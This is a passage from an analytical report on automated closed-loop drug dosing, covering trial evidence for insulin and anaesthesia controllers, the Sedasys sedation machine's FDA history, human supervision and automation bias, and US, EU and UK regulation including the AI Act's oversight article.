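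Both groups should also get the same attention from staff. In the iLet trial, 53 people in the device group made 64 unscheduled visits, while nine people in usual care made 12. In the Dutch trial, the adolescents had several days of coaching before the device period, and staff then checked their glucose twice a day. Some of the benefit may have come from the staff, which weakens the trials as evidence for a device meant to work without them.

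### Evidence from the operating theatre

Hospital trials are smaller, and the best known tested several automated controllers at once. *Anesthetic Management Using Multiple Closed-loop Systems and Delayed Neurocognitive Recovery* (Joosten and colleagues, 2020) reported a randomised trial of 90 patients aged 60 or over who were having major surgery. Anaesthetists adjusted everything by hand in one group, while three independent controllers managed the other group's anaesthetic and painkiller, fluids, and ventilator.

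The main outcome was the change in score on a 30-point test of memory and thinking a week after surgery. The median score fell by one point in the manual group and did not change in the automated group (P = 0.033). Patients in the automated group also spent less time too deeply anaesthetised and received less excess fluid.

The researchers deserve credit for measuring something patients would notice, but one point on a 30-point test is a small difference, and its confidence interval reached zero. Because all three controllers ran together, nobody can tell which of them helped. Avoiding deep anaesthesia may not explain the result. The BALANCED trial (2019), which compared lighter and deeper anaesthesia in more than 6,600 older patients, found no significant difference in deaths within a year.

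Blood-pressure loops have produced larger effects on a narrower measure. In 2021 Joosten and colleagues tested a closed loop for noradrenaline, combined with software that advised on fluids, in a trial of 38 surgical patients. Patients had low blood pressure for 1.2% of the operation with the system, compared with 21.5% under manual care. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the trial was too small to show whether it prevents kidney injury or heart attacks.

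The rare-harm calculation also works for operations, with N as the number of patients. If about half of the 215 patients in the blood-pressure trials that Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues pooled were on a loop, and none was seriously harmed, the true risk could still be nearly 3%, or about one patient in 36. A hospital that used such a loop for 1,000 operations a year would want evidence that the risk is much lower.

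In these trials a clinician was present and could take over, so the results apply to a controller supervised by an attentive professional. They are not evidence that the controller can safely be left alone, or that one anaesthetist can safely cover three rooms. A manufacturer that wants permission for either arrangement should test the system with that staffing and record every intervention, because some interventions will have prevented the harm the trial was meant to measure.

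## Deciding who must watch and who takes over

In most hospital trials of dosing systems, a clinician stood by to take over. A committee that approves such a system for ordinary use has to decide who will do this and whether they are able to. Naming a supervisor may not make the system safer, because people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, and some failures leave very little time to respond.

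### Why people watch automation badly

Automation bias is the tendency to believe an automated system's output without checking it. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI program. Very experienced readers rated 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%.

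Complacency means checking a machine less because it has been reliable. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh showed this effect in 1993 with a flight simulation in which people watched an automated system while doing other tasks. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it varied. Someone whose insulin pump has worked for 500 nights has the same reason to stop checking it.

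Supervisors can also lose track of what the system is doing and of the patient's condition. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* explains that people may then be unprepared when they get control back, and that overload, complexity and fatigue make this worse. A dosing system is most likely to hand back control in an emergency, when all three are common.

Skills also fade. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopy. In procedures without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

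None of these experiments involved a dosing system, and an anaesthetist whose patient turns blue has a much stronger cue that something is wrong than a radiologist given a misleading label. Dosing by hand is demanding too, and *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems* argues that closed loops could relieve clinicians of tasks that need a lot of attention but little thought. That is a good reason to automate dosing, but watching a controller also needs a lot of attention and little thought.

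### How a closed loop can silence an alarm

Supervisors rely on alarms, but a blood-pressure loop that keeps raising the dose during a slow bleed can delay them. Suppose that without the drug the pressure would fall by r mmHg per minute from a starting value P, and that the alarm sounds at A. If the drug can make up at most D mmHg before the pump reaches its limit, the alarm sounds after

t = (P − A + D) / r

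minutes. With a starting pressure of 75, an alarm at 65 and a fall of 1 mmHg per minute, the alarm sounds after 10 minutes if there is no loop. If the drug can make up 30 mmHg, it sounds after 40 minutes. A patient bleeding at a steady rate has then lost four times as much blood, and the pump is already at its maximum.

An alarm on the dose can recover the lost time. If it sounds once the drug is offsetting a 10 mmHg fall in pressure, staff hear it at 10 minutes, when they would have heard the pressure alarm without the loop. In practice, patients' responses to the drug vary, so the manufacturer would have to choose a rise in the infusion rate as the trigger and accept some false alarms.

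Well-controlled blood pressure is also weak evidence that a patient is stable. In *Closed-loop automated critical care as proof-of-concept study for resuscitation*, a controller kept the blood pressure of pigs in severe shock out of the low range about 85% of the time, but one pig died suddenly late in the experiment. The researchers couldn't determine why, and the controller may have had nothing to do with it.

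Extra oxygen can hide failing breathing in much the same way. A pulse oximeter, the light sensor clipped to a finger, measures oxygen in the blood. That level can stay normal for four or five minutes after breathing stops, according to an expert quoted in *Catastrophic sedation errors occur because capnography is not used*. A capnometer, which measures carbon dioxide in exhaled breath, sets off an alarm in 20 to 30 seconds.

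### Is there time to take over?

A supervisor can prevent harm only if

time to detect + time to notice + time to reach + time to act < time to serious harm

The first term is how long the device takes to detect the fault, and the second is how long a person takes to notice the alarm. The time to act includes the time the treatment needs to work. A committee should use slow but plausible times rather than averages, which don't show the nights when nobody wakes up.

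Too much propofol can stop a patient's breathing, and no drug reverses its effects. Roth and colleagues give a limit of less than five minutes for opioid overdoses, which is a reasonable guide here too. Counting five minutes from the last breath is cautious, since a patient who has been breathing extra oxygen has some in reserve.

Interrupted insulin causes harm much more slowly. Zisser (2008) found that glucose rose by roughly 1 mg/dL for each minute a pump was disconnected. At that rate, if a tube blocks when glucose is 120 mg/dL and the alarm is set at 250, the alarm sounds after about 130 minutes. Guerci and colleagues (1999) stopped the pumps of people with type 1 diabetes for five hours, under supervision, to measure the rise in glucose and ketones, the acids that cause ketoacidosis. Five hours is a reasonable working limit on an interruption for a healthy adult, though someone who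 is ill may have less time.

The detection times and limits in this table come from those sources. The other times are assumptions, which a committee should replace with measurements.

| Situation | Detect | Notice | Reach | Act | Total | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol, nurse at the bedside, carbon dioxide alarm | 30 s | 10 s | 0 | 1 min | 1 min 40 s | 5 min |
| Propofol, nurse at the bedside, oxygen alarm only | 5 min | 10 s | 0 | 1 min | 6 min 10 s | 5 min |
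| Propofol, carbon dioxide alarm, only rescuer three minutes away | 30 s | 10 s | 3 min | 1 min | 4 min 40 s | 5 min |
| Blocked insulin tube, user asleep | 2 h 10 min | 1 h | 0 | 1 h 15 min | 4 h 25 min | 5 h |

The second row makes the oximeter look slightly worse than it is, because the oxygen reserve that delays its alarm also delays the harm. But by the time the alarm sounds, the patient has used up that reserve. In the third row, the rescuer has 20 seconds to spare, and a delay such as a locked door could use them up.

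Propofol sedation therefore needs a capnometer and someone beside the patient who can open an airway and ventilate by hand. A person with diabetes can supervise an insulin pump at home, even though they sleep part of the time. The weakest assumption is that they will wake within the hour allowed. Buckingham and colleagues (2005) filmed 20 children and teenagers who slept with glucose alarms, and a third of the alarm episodes didn't wake them. Setting the alarm at 200 would gain 50 minutes, and sending it to a relative's phone would let someone else respond if the user slept through it.

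The same sleeping user fails the test if the pump gives too much insulin, because seriously low blood sugar can develop within an hour. The dose cap and the fallback mode have to protect the user from that fault.

### How Sedasys controlled propofol

Sedasys was a test of whether a machine and a specially trained nurse could replace an anaesthetist in the room. American gastroenterologists usually sedated patients for colonoscopy with midazolam and an opioid, given by a nurse. Propofol wears off faster, but its US label restricts its administration to people trained in general anaesthesia who are not also performing the procedure. A gastroenterologists' association petitioned the FDA to remove that restriction. The agency refused in August 2010, according to the American Society of Anesthesiologists' *FDA upholds ASA stance on safe use of propofol* (2010).

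The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes Sedasys, a machine developed by Ethicon Endo-Surgery, a Johnson & Johnson company. The team entered an initial maintenance rate of at most 75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. Sedasys calculated a loading dose, gave it over three minutes and then ran at the chosen rate. The team could raise the rate only once every three minutes, by an amount that depended on whether the patient still squeezed a handset when prompted.

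Without a person's instruction, Sedasys could only lower the dose. If oxygen saturation fell to 92%, it paused the propofol and later resumed at a lower rate. If breathing stopped or saturation fell further, it stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it. It also controlled the oxygen supply, raising the flow from the usual 2 litres a minute to 8 when saturation fell below 96%, and to 12 at 88% or less. Low blood pressure set off an alarm but didn't stop the drug, because the cause might be a fainting reaction, for which less propofol was the wrong treatment.

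The team could also press a button for an extra dose of 0.25 mg per kilogram, and did so at least once in 77% of colonoscopies. The button locked only for 90 seconds after each dose. If the patient had stopped breathing, Sedasys displayed a warning but still gave the dose. The designers thus left the decision to the clinician even when the machine had the strongest evidence of danger.

### The trial and the refusal

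In 2007 researchers at eight US sites randomised 1,000 patients to Sedasys or to the usual midazolam and opioid. Gastroenterologists and nurses gave the sedation in both groups. The main outcome combined how far and for how long a patient's oxygen saturation fell below 90%. Sedasys patients did better in colonoscopy, averaging 17.8 against 98.8 (P = 0.004). In upper endoscopy, where the doctor passes a tube down the throat, the difference was not statistically significant.

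| Outcome | Sedasys | Midazolam and opioid |
|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen, colonoscopy | 5% | 15% |
| No breathing for over 30 seconds, colonoscopy | 35% | 33% |
| Average recovery time, colonoscopy | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Sedation deeper than intended, all patients | 12 of 496 | 5 of 504 |
| General anaesthesia, all patients | 5 | 1 |

The first two rows show that patients stopped breathing about equally often in both groups, but fewer in the Sedasys group ran low on oxygen. The trial required at least 2 litres of oxygen a minute for everyone, and Sedasys automatically raised the flow when saturation dropped. Some of its advantage on the main outcome probably came from that extra oxygen, which a nurse could have given without the machine.

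The evidence of harm was also limited. Unintended deep sedation was 2.4 times as common with Sedasys, but there were only 17 cases, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.9 to 6.9. No Sedasys patient had a serious adverse event, but the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 165.

In May 2009 an FDA advisory panel voted 8 to 2 that the device was approvable with conditions. All ten members wanted one person whose only job was to watch the device and manage the patient's airway. The panel also asked for training in airway management, a controlled launch and a study after approval.

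The FDA's device centre nevertheless refused approval, sending a "not approvable" letter in February 2010 and a formal denial that October. The FDA's *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* (2011), a notice of the appeal hearing, gives both sides' arguments. The centre considered the cases of deep sedation a "serious safety signal" and objected that no study had tested whether the company's training worked. Ethicon answered that the five episodes of general anaesthesia were brief, and that none of those patients stopped breathing or ran low on oxygen. It also argued that the trial had validated the training.

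They also disagreed about the comparison group. Ethicon had compared Sedasys with the sedation it would replace, while the centre wanted a comparison with propofol given by people trained in anaesthesia. Both comparisons were relevant. Ready (2016), in *Anesthesia Use for Colonoscopy Attracts New Scrutiny*, cites research showing that anaesthesia staff were involved in about 14% of US colonoscopies in 2003, over 30% in 2009 and close to 50% in 2013. For a growing share of patients, the realistic alternative to Sedasys was therefore an anaesthetist, and the trial did not test whether those patients would be as safe without one.

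The hearing never took place because Ethicon withdrew its appeal on 28 November 2011, according to a second FDA notice with the same title (2011). FDAnews' *Ethicon Drops Sedasys PMA Appeal As FDA Agrees to “Expeditious” Review* (2011) reports that the company withdrew because the agency had agreed to look at the application again.

### Approval with an anaesthetist on site

The FDA approved Sedasys on 3 May 2013 for adults who were healthy or had only mild disease. The person giving the sedation had to be trained in propofol's effects and in managing a blocked airway, and could not take part in the procedure. An anaesthesia professional also had to be "immediately available", which the FDA defined as on site to respond to an emergency. The FDA set no response time in minutes, so someone at the far end of a large hospital might have qualified.

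Ethicon had to run two studies to find out whether the FDA could drop the on-site rule. The first would record how trained users responded to alarms in 866 patients, and a single confirmed failure to respond could keep the rule in place. The second would enrol 7,430 patients and count how often an anaesthesia professional had to rescue one. Two rescues, or one caused by poor training, would keep the rule in place. The FDA aimed for 99% confidence that the rescue rate was no higher than 1 in 1,000, and one rescue in 7,430 patients would meet that aim, with an upper bound of about 0.9 per 1,000.

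The FDA's *Post-Approval Studies (PAS) Database* lists both studies as terminated, and ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Sedasys Post Approval Study Users Response to System Alarms* gives an enrolment of 51 for the first. Even if care teams had answered every alarm for all 51 patients, a failure rate of 1 in 17 patients would still be possible. Nobody therefore knows whether Sedasys would have been safe without an anaesthetist in the building.

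### What the anaesthetists and the company argued

Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* reports that the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) objected to the device's lack of safety data, its limited ability to measure oxygen and carbon dioxide, and its inability to prevent or manage loss of consciousness. In a statement on deep sedation, the ASA also warns that people without anaesthesia training may not realise that sedation can deepen into general anaesthesia, and may cause it by accident. The 12 cases of unintended deep sedation make this a reasonable worry.

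In Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System For Healthy Patients* (2013), Ethicon argued that patients sedated with Sedasys had fewer and milder drops in oxygen and recovered faster. The trial's principal investigator added that simple cases don't need the most highly trained staff. Both he and anaesthetists had a financial interest in the question, since he was a paid consultant to the company and they stood to lose work if Sedasys succeeded.

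In 2022 the American Society of Anesthesiologists told the FDA that the operating room would be a particularly safe place for closed-loop anaesthesia devices, because an anaesthesia provider is always there. The society therefore didn't oppose automation in general. Its position is consistent with the takeover test, since a machine that passes with an anaesthetist in the room can fail if the anaesthetist is three floors away.

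### Why Johnson & Johnson stopped selling it

Ethicon announced in March 2016 that it was leaving the Sedasys business. It said it wanted to invest in products with better growth prospects, and it told Ready that safety concerns had not led to the decision. The public record fits this account. Sedasys went on sale in October 2014, and only four hospitals were using it by mid-2015, according to Gizmodo Australia. Gapinski, in *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*, notes that Johnson & Johnson had announced about 3,000 job cuts in its device business shortly before. *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system*, in Becker's ASC Review, cites a company insider on disappointing sales.

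Accounts differ on why so few hospitals bought Sedasys. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study* blames anaesthesiologists' opposition and the machine's inability to raise the dose by itself, though it could lower it. *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* (Mahmoud and Mason, 2018) adds that dosing was too slow for short upper endoscopies, and that the limit of moderate sedation left patients and doctors dissatisfied. But physicians in the trial rated their satisfaction at 92 out of 100 with Sedasys and 76 without it, and one Seattle hospital told Ready that it was strongly interested in continuing to use the machine.

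Cost may matter more. Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) put sedation at $150 to $200 per procedure with Sedasys, compared with $2,000 with an anaesthesia professional. A Chicago anaesthesiologist told Ready that he was unsure the savings would cover the disposable parts. The on-site rule probably hurt sales too, because a clinic without an anaesthetist couldn't use the machine, and a hospital saved less if it had to keep an anaesthetist available. Nobody has tested any of these explanations, so the withdrawal is poor evidence either that automated sedation is unsafe or that professional opposition drove a safe product off the market.

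### When a human supervisor adds safety

A supervisor is most useful when they have information that the controller lacks. An anaesthetist can see blood in the suction bottle, hear the surgeon react and feel a pulse. A nurse in a control room who sees only the controller's sensor reading will usually make the same mistake as the controller. A second measurement helps, although *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* points out that automatic blood-pressure cuffs can also misread.

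The supervisor also needs enough time, the skill to treat the patient, permission to stop the machine and no competing task. If any of these is missing, the oversight is nominal. It may formally satisfy a legal duty, such as the EU AI Act's oversight requirement, and it may leave the supervisor to take the blame, but it doesn't make the patient safer. The sleeping insulin user can effectively supervise for a blocked tube but only nominally for a sudden overdose, so a committee should judge oversight separately for each fault.

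More human control can reduce safety. The Sedasys button let a clinician give propofol to a patient who wasn't breathing, and an insulin pump user worried about a high reading may add a correction dose on top of the pump's own. A good design makes it easy for a person to stop the drug and harder to add more.

### Staffing, training and practice

A standard should state the longest acceptable response time for each fault and require the manufacturer to show that real users meet it. The test should use alarms that come without warning, at night or in the middle of other work, because people who know they are in an alarm test respond unusually well.

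Guideline Central's *Sedation and Anesthesia in GI Endoscopy* (2018) recommends trained staff dedicated to uninterrupted monitoring and at least one person with advanced life support skills. According to the guideline, pulse oximetry is no substitute for monitoring breathing. A standard for automated propofol should keep all of these recommendations but replace the phrase "immediately available" with a specific number of minutes.

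A hospital that wants one anaesthetist to cover several rooms should calculate how often two patients will need them at once. Suppose each of three patients needs hands-on help for 10% of the operation, at unrelated times. When one has an emergency, the chance that at least one of the other two already needs the anaesthetist is

1 − 0.9² = 0.19

or about one in five. Each room would therefore need someone who could keep the patient alive until the anaesthetist arrived. The risk is higher if a software fault or power cut affects all three rooms together.

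Training should cover failures more than normal operation, which the machine mostly handles. The Sedasys course combined online teaching with five simulated scenarios, a sensible format whose effect on patients nobody measured. *Training and Resources Related to the Administration of Sedation by Nurses* says that nurses who give sedation still lack common training programmes, so a standard can't assume that a job title guarantees the skill. It should require at least:

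- taking over from the machine in a simulation, including one case where the main reading looks normal
- ventilating a patient by hand, for staff who supervise sedation
- working out and injecting a manual dose, for insulin users and carers
- repeating these at fixed intervals, with more practice for anyone who fails

No good evidence shows how often anaesthetists should be tested on setting doses by hand. A yearly test is a reasonable start, and the hospital can test more often if many people fail. Anaesthetists could also set doses by hand in some real cases. But if the automatic system gives better results, those patients would get slightly worse care so that their doctor can maintain the skill, so anaesthetists should practise in simulation first.

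At each annual review, the clinic should also check that insulin users have a working pen, in-date insulin, ketone strips and a written record of their background dose. The pump normally stores that dose, so they may not be able to look it up if the pump fails.

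## Obtaining legal permission to market and use the system

Before a hospital can use a dosing system, the system needs legal permission as well as good supervision. Device law determines whether the manufacturer may sell it, and separate laws determine who may prescribe the drug it delivers. An insulin loop usually satisfies both, since a regulator has allowed the device on the market and a clinician has prescribed the insulin. In 2026 the US state of Utah tested a different arrangement, in which the software itself authorises the prescription.

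### Three routes through the FDA

The FDA puts devices into three classes, with class III for the highest risk. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) explains that a new device with no equivalent on the market automatically starts in class III, whatever its actual risk, and stays there until the FDA reclassifies it.

A class III device needs premarket approval. The manufacturer has to show, usually with its own clinical trials, reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. The approval covers only that product, so a competitor with a similar device needs its own. Sedasys was approved this way, as was the MiniMed 670G insulin system in 2016.

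A manufacturer can request De Novo classification for a new device if the FDA thinks general rules and some specific ones, called special controls, can manage its risks. Tandem Diabetes Care did this in July 2019 for Control-IQ, software that adjusts insulin. In December 2019 the FDA created a new class II device type for it, the "interoperable automated glycemic controller". Every later device of that type must also meet the special controls.

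Later manufacturers can then seek 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the law, by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already legally sold. In practice, the device must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise a new kind of safety question. FDA's *Product Classification* database lists this as the route for glycemic controllers, and Omnipod 5 was cleared this way.

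Clearance by equivalence is cheaper and faster, which helps patients get new systems. The usual objection is that if each device is slightly worse than the one its manufacturer compared it with, the fifth could be much worse than the first. Special controls reduce this risk because every device has to meet them, however good or bad its predecessor was.

The insulin classification covers only glucose control, so a company could not use it to sell a closed-loop anaesthesia system in the US. Without another suitable predecessor, the company would have to seek premarket approval or a new classification.

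### The special controls, one by one

The regulation 21 CFR 862.1356 is probably the closest thing in US law to a binding standard for automatic dosing. It sets special controls for software that calculates doses from glucose and other readings and commands a connected pump.

Paragraph (b)(1) covers testing. The manufacturer needs clinical data collected under realistic conditions from people like the intended users. If the controller works with several kinds of insulin, the manufacturer needs data for each one or a good reason for not having it. The manufacturer also has to show in a separate study that users can operate the device safely. The FDA can also require the manufacturer to collect data after launch to look for rare harms.

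The rest of (b)(1) is about the other equipment. The manufacturer must specify how well a sensor or pump has to perform before the controller may use it, and what kind of phone or other device may run the software. It must show that treatment stays safe when a connection drops and when it comes back. Its tests must include faults that happen while the connection is down, such as a tube blocking while the phone is out of range. It must also agree with the makers of the sensor and pump on who handles complaints and who reports and investigates injuries, because otherwise each company could assume that another had reported a death.

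Under (b)(2), the manufacturer has to document how it controls each hazard. A traceability analysis must link every hazard to a control, and every control to a test on the final design. A company that tested its low-glucose cut-off on a prototype and then rewrote the code would have to test the cut-off again.

Paragraph (b)(3) requires the devices to pair securely and exchange data accurately. They must also share information that affects dosing, such as battery level, the insulin left in the pump and the remaining life of the sensor. If the controller receives data outside the specified bounds, it must keep operating safely. The manufacturer must also have a safe way to update the software.

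Paragraph (b)(4) requires a log of at least:

- the controller's commands, and the confirmations it gets back
- malfunctions of the controller, pump or sensor
- alarms, and whether anyone acknowledged them
- connections made and lost

This improves on the IEC standard in one respect, because a log of commands and confirmations shows what the controller commanded and whether the pump responded. But the list omits glucose readings, the target and the user's settings. A log that met only this minimum could show that the controller commanded four units at 2:10 a.m. and that the pump confirmed the command, but not the reason for that dose. Manufacturers generally do store glucose readings, but a buyer should confirm that a particular system does.

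Under paragraphs (b)(5) and (b)(6), the controller may take glucose readings only from sensors cleared as "integrated" monitors and command only pumps cleared for use with separate controllers, unless the FDA accepts an alternative. Each part of the loop therefore has its own regulation. A company can replace one part without seeking permission for the whole system again, though it must still validate the new combination.

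Paragraph (b)(7) requires a training plan for both health professionals and users, which may include advice to help prescribers choose suitable patients. Under paragraph (b)(8), the label must warn against use in children unless there is evidence that the device is safe for them, name any group for whom it is unsafe, and list the compatible drugs, sensors and pumps. The label must also describe how the device performed in its study, including how often users had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis. These figures are useful to a patient comparing two systems, although they come from different trials and are not directly comparable.

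### What the special controls leave out

The regulation sets no maximum dose, minimum time in range or maximum acceptable rate of severe hypoglycaemia. The phrase "appropriate, as determined by FDA" appears in it ten times. A manufacturer that has read the regulation may therefore still have to ask the agency how well its controller needs to perform.

The FDA's rules for integrated glucose sensors require, with statistical confidence, that more than 87% of readings across the measuring range fall within 20% of a laboratory value. The agency may have had good reason not to set similar numerical requirements for controllers. Sensor readings can be compared directly with laboratory values, while a controller's results depend on who uses it. A rule that required 70% time in range would exclude systems that fall short of it but still help people with poor glucose control. A limit written in 2019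 might also be too lenient by now.

A numerical dose limit, or at least a requirement that the manufacturer set one and explain it, would be easier to justify. In the earlier example, a sensor reads 270 mg/dL when glucose is really 120. The rule about data outside the specified bounds doesn't help, because 270 is an ordinary reading for someone with diabetes. Paragraph (b)(2) requires the manufacturer to treat false readings as a hazard and validate a control for them, but the control need not be a dose cap that works independently of the sensor.

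The regulation also barely addresses supervision. The FDA based the special controls on a list of 12 health risks, five of which concern connected devices or data links. The list mentions neither automation bias nor users sleeping through alarms, although a good user study might reveal both. The manufacturer doesn't have to state who should be watching or how quickly they must respond. That may be tolerable for an insulin pump at home, but copying these controls for a blood-pressure drug would leave out supervision, the issue that mattered most in the Sedasys dispute.

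Hybrid and fully closed loops can both fit the definition, which doesn't mention meals. The regulation also doesn't distinguish controllers that follow written rules from those trained on data. A manufacturer that removes meal announcements or replaces its algorithm with a neural network may therefore stay within the same device type if the FDA accepts that the change raises no different questions of safety. That decision depends on the evidence for the particular product, so a hospital should read the FDA's decision summary rather than rely on the word "cleared".

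### Europe puts closed loops in its highest class

The European Union regulates the same systems under its Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Rule 22 puts a device in class III if it treats a patient and contains a diagnostic function that "significantly determines the patient management by the device". Its examples are closed-loop systems and automatic defibrillators. An ordinary infusion pump doesn't fall under this rule because it has no diagnostic function. Software that only recommends a dose falls under Rule 11, where the class depends on how much harm a wrong recommendation could do.

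A notified body, usually a private company designated by a national authority, must assess a class III device before it goes on sale. The manufacturer must normally run its own clinical investigation. It can rely on another company's equivalent device only if a contract gives it continuing access to that device's full technical documentation, and competitors rarely agree to this. In the US, a company seeking clearance can compare its device with another company's without that company's permission.

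The EU treats an insulin loop as highest-risk and the US treats it as moderate-risk, but the US has more specific rules on logging, pairing and lost connections for a dosing controller. The EU's safety requirements apply to devices in general, such as the requirements that software be reliable and that benefits outweigh risks. European manufacturers usually fill this gap by following technical standards. A system can also reach Europe first despite the higher risk class, as CamAPS Liberty did.

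Under the European scheme, an independent panel of experts must review the notified body's assessment of the clinical evidence for some high-risk devices, namely class III implants and class IIb devices that deliver medicines. This leaves an odd gap. On the rule's plain wording, an ordinary class IIb infusion pump can go to the panel, but a closed-loop system worn outside the body does not have to, because it is in class III but is not an implant.

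Some insulin loops still on sale were certified under the directive that the regulation replaced. That directive had no equivalent of Rule 22. Manufacturers can keep selling these loops until the end of 2027 if they meet certain conditions, including not significantly changing the design. A hospital buying one now should ask which law it was certified under and what will happen to supplies and support in 2028.

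### When the AI Act will apply

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but its requirements take effect in stages. The most important ones for a dosing system apply to "high-risk" AI. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if a notified body must assess the device, as is the case for every class III device.

As of December 2026, those duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally had them start on 2 August 2027. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 on 2 August 2028. A system already on the EU market before the duties start will have to meet them only if its manufacturer later changes its design significantly.

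The AI Act's high-risk duties may never apply directly to medical devices. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of device law that would move medical devices into a different part of the Act. The duties would then apply to manufacturers only if the Commission wrote similar ones into the device rules. Supporters argue that manufacturers would otherwise have to satisfy two overlapping laws for one product. Opponents argue that device law has no detailed equivalent of the AI Act's article on human oversight, so patients could lose that protection for years while the Commission drafted a replacement. Because the reform is still a proposal, a company designing a system for sale in 2029 would be wise to plan for the duties.

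Not every controller counts as AI under the Act. The definition covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, and the Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A neural network meets the definition, but the 1977 blood-pressure controller, with its one-line formula, almost certainly doesn't. Manufacturers of many insulin controllers can't be sure whether the definition covers their products, because engineers write a model of the body by hand and the software then calculates the best dose from it. As a result, the manufacturers of two pumps that behave alike could have different legal duties.

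### Human oversight of a device built to dose alone

Article 14 of the AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight has to match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each output, so it doesn't automatically rule out a device that doses without anyone's approval. The article requires two people to confirm outputs only for certain systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features.

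The person overseeing the system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- to understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves strangely
- to stay aware of automation bias
- to interpret its output correctly
- to ignore, override or reverse the output
- to stop the system safely

An anaesthetist beside a patient can do most of these things, and so can an insulin user who is awake. Neither can reverse a dose, because nobody can take insulin back out of the body. The nearest equivalent is to give sugar or glucagon, so a manufacturer could fairly argue that "reverse" must mean correcting the dose's effect.

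A sleeping user cannot provide the oversight that Article 14 requires, and the law could develop in two ways. On a strict reading, the system does not comply for a third of the day. On a flexible reading, the manufacturer can rely on dose caps, alarms and a fallback mode overnight because these are proportionate to the risk, and the user oversees the device by choosing to turn it on at bedtime. The flexible reading seems better because the strict one would rule out automatic dosing at night, when it helps most. But the flexible reading makes sense only if the manufacturer openly treats the caps as the main overnight protection.

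The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This duty suits hospitals better than homes, because the Act exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. No one is then legally obliged to make sure that the person watching an insulin loop at home is able to do it. The clinic that prescribes the loop is the obvious candidate for this duty, but it may not count as the user of the system.

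### Data protection and automated doses

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The Court of Justice has not ruled on whether setting a drug dose is such a decision, but a dose that could cause a seizure is surely significant.

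Every dosing decision uses health data, and the law generally allows automated decisions based on such data only if the patient gives explicit consent or if EU or national law permits them for reasons of substantial public interest. Explicit consent works well for an insulin loop, and a clinic can ask for it together with consent to treatment. The patient must also have access to human intervention. Contesting a dose after the pump has delivered it would be pointless, so in practice the patient should be able to reach a clinician who can change the settings or return them to manual dosing.

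The GDPR lets organisations use health data to protect the life of someone who can't consent, but Article 22 doesn't list this as a ground for fully automated decisions. An intensive-care unit would therefore need a national law that allowed it to put an unconscious patient on an unsupervised controller without prior consent. This problem doesn't arise for someone who agrees in advance to wear an overdose injector.

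The hospital could avoid Article 22 by ensuring that the decision isn't *solely* automated. European data protection authorities say that a person with the authority and competence to change the result must be meaningfully involved. An intensive-care nurse who checks the patient and adjusts the infusion probably satisfies this, but one who signs a form at the end of the shift does not. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, software that only recommends doses might fall under Article 22 if staff accept nearly every recommendation.

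The GDPR doesn't cover people who handle their own data for purely personal purposes. If an insulin controller runs entirely on the user's phone and sends nothing to the manufacturer or clinic, Article 22 may not apply to any organisation. Most commercial systems do send data to a company. In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that businesses could more easily use automated decisions in contracts, while keeping the stricter conditions for health data.

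### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still uses its Medical Devices Regulations of 2002, which follow the EU's older directives. The British regulations have no equivalent of Rule 22, so an insulin loop assessed under them would normally be in class IIb. Most manufacturers don't need that assessment, because the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency also accepts devices with a valid European certificate. It will accept devices certified under the current EU regulation until June 2030, and the government has proposed to make this permanent. Northern Ireland applies the EU regulation. The UK has no counterpart to the AI Act. Its data protection law still restricts fully automated decisions that use health data, although Parliament relaxed the law in 2025.

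| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class of an insulin loop | II, if it meets the special controls | III | Usually IIb, or accepted with a European certificate |
| Who assesses it | FDA | Notified body | UK approved body, or the EU notified body |
| Relying on a competitor's device | Allowed through clearance | Only with a contract for access to its documentation | Depends on the route |
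| Specific rules for dosing controllers | Yes | No | No |
| Numerical limit on doses | No | No | No |
| Legal duty to design for human oversight | No general duty | From August 2028 for AI, unless the reform removes it | No general duty |

### Who may prescribe

Permission to sell a dosing system doesn't allow the system to prescribe. State law in the US and national law in Europe determine who may prescribe drugs.

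Insulin loops mostly avoid the problem. A clinician decides that the patient needs insulin, prescribes it along with the pump and sensor, and agrees on the first settings. The controller then sets how much of the prescribed drug to give at each moment, much as hospital nurses have done for decades. A doctor may order noradrenaline "to keep mean pressure above 65", and a nurse adjusts the infusion all night without asking for a new prescription.

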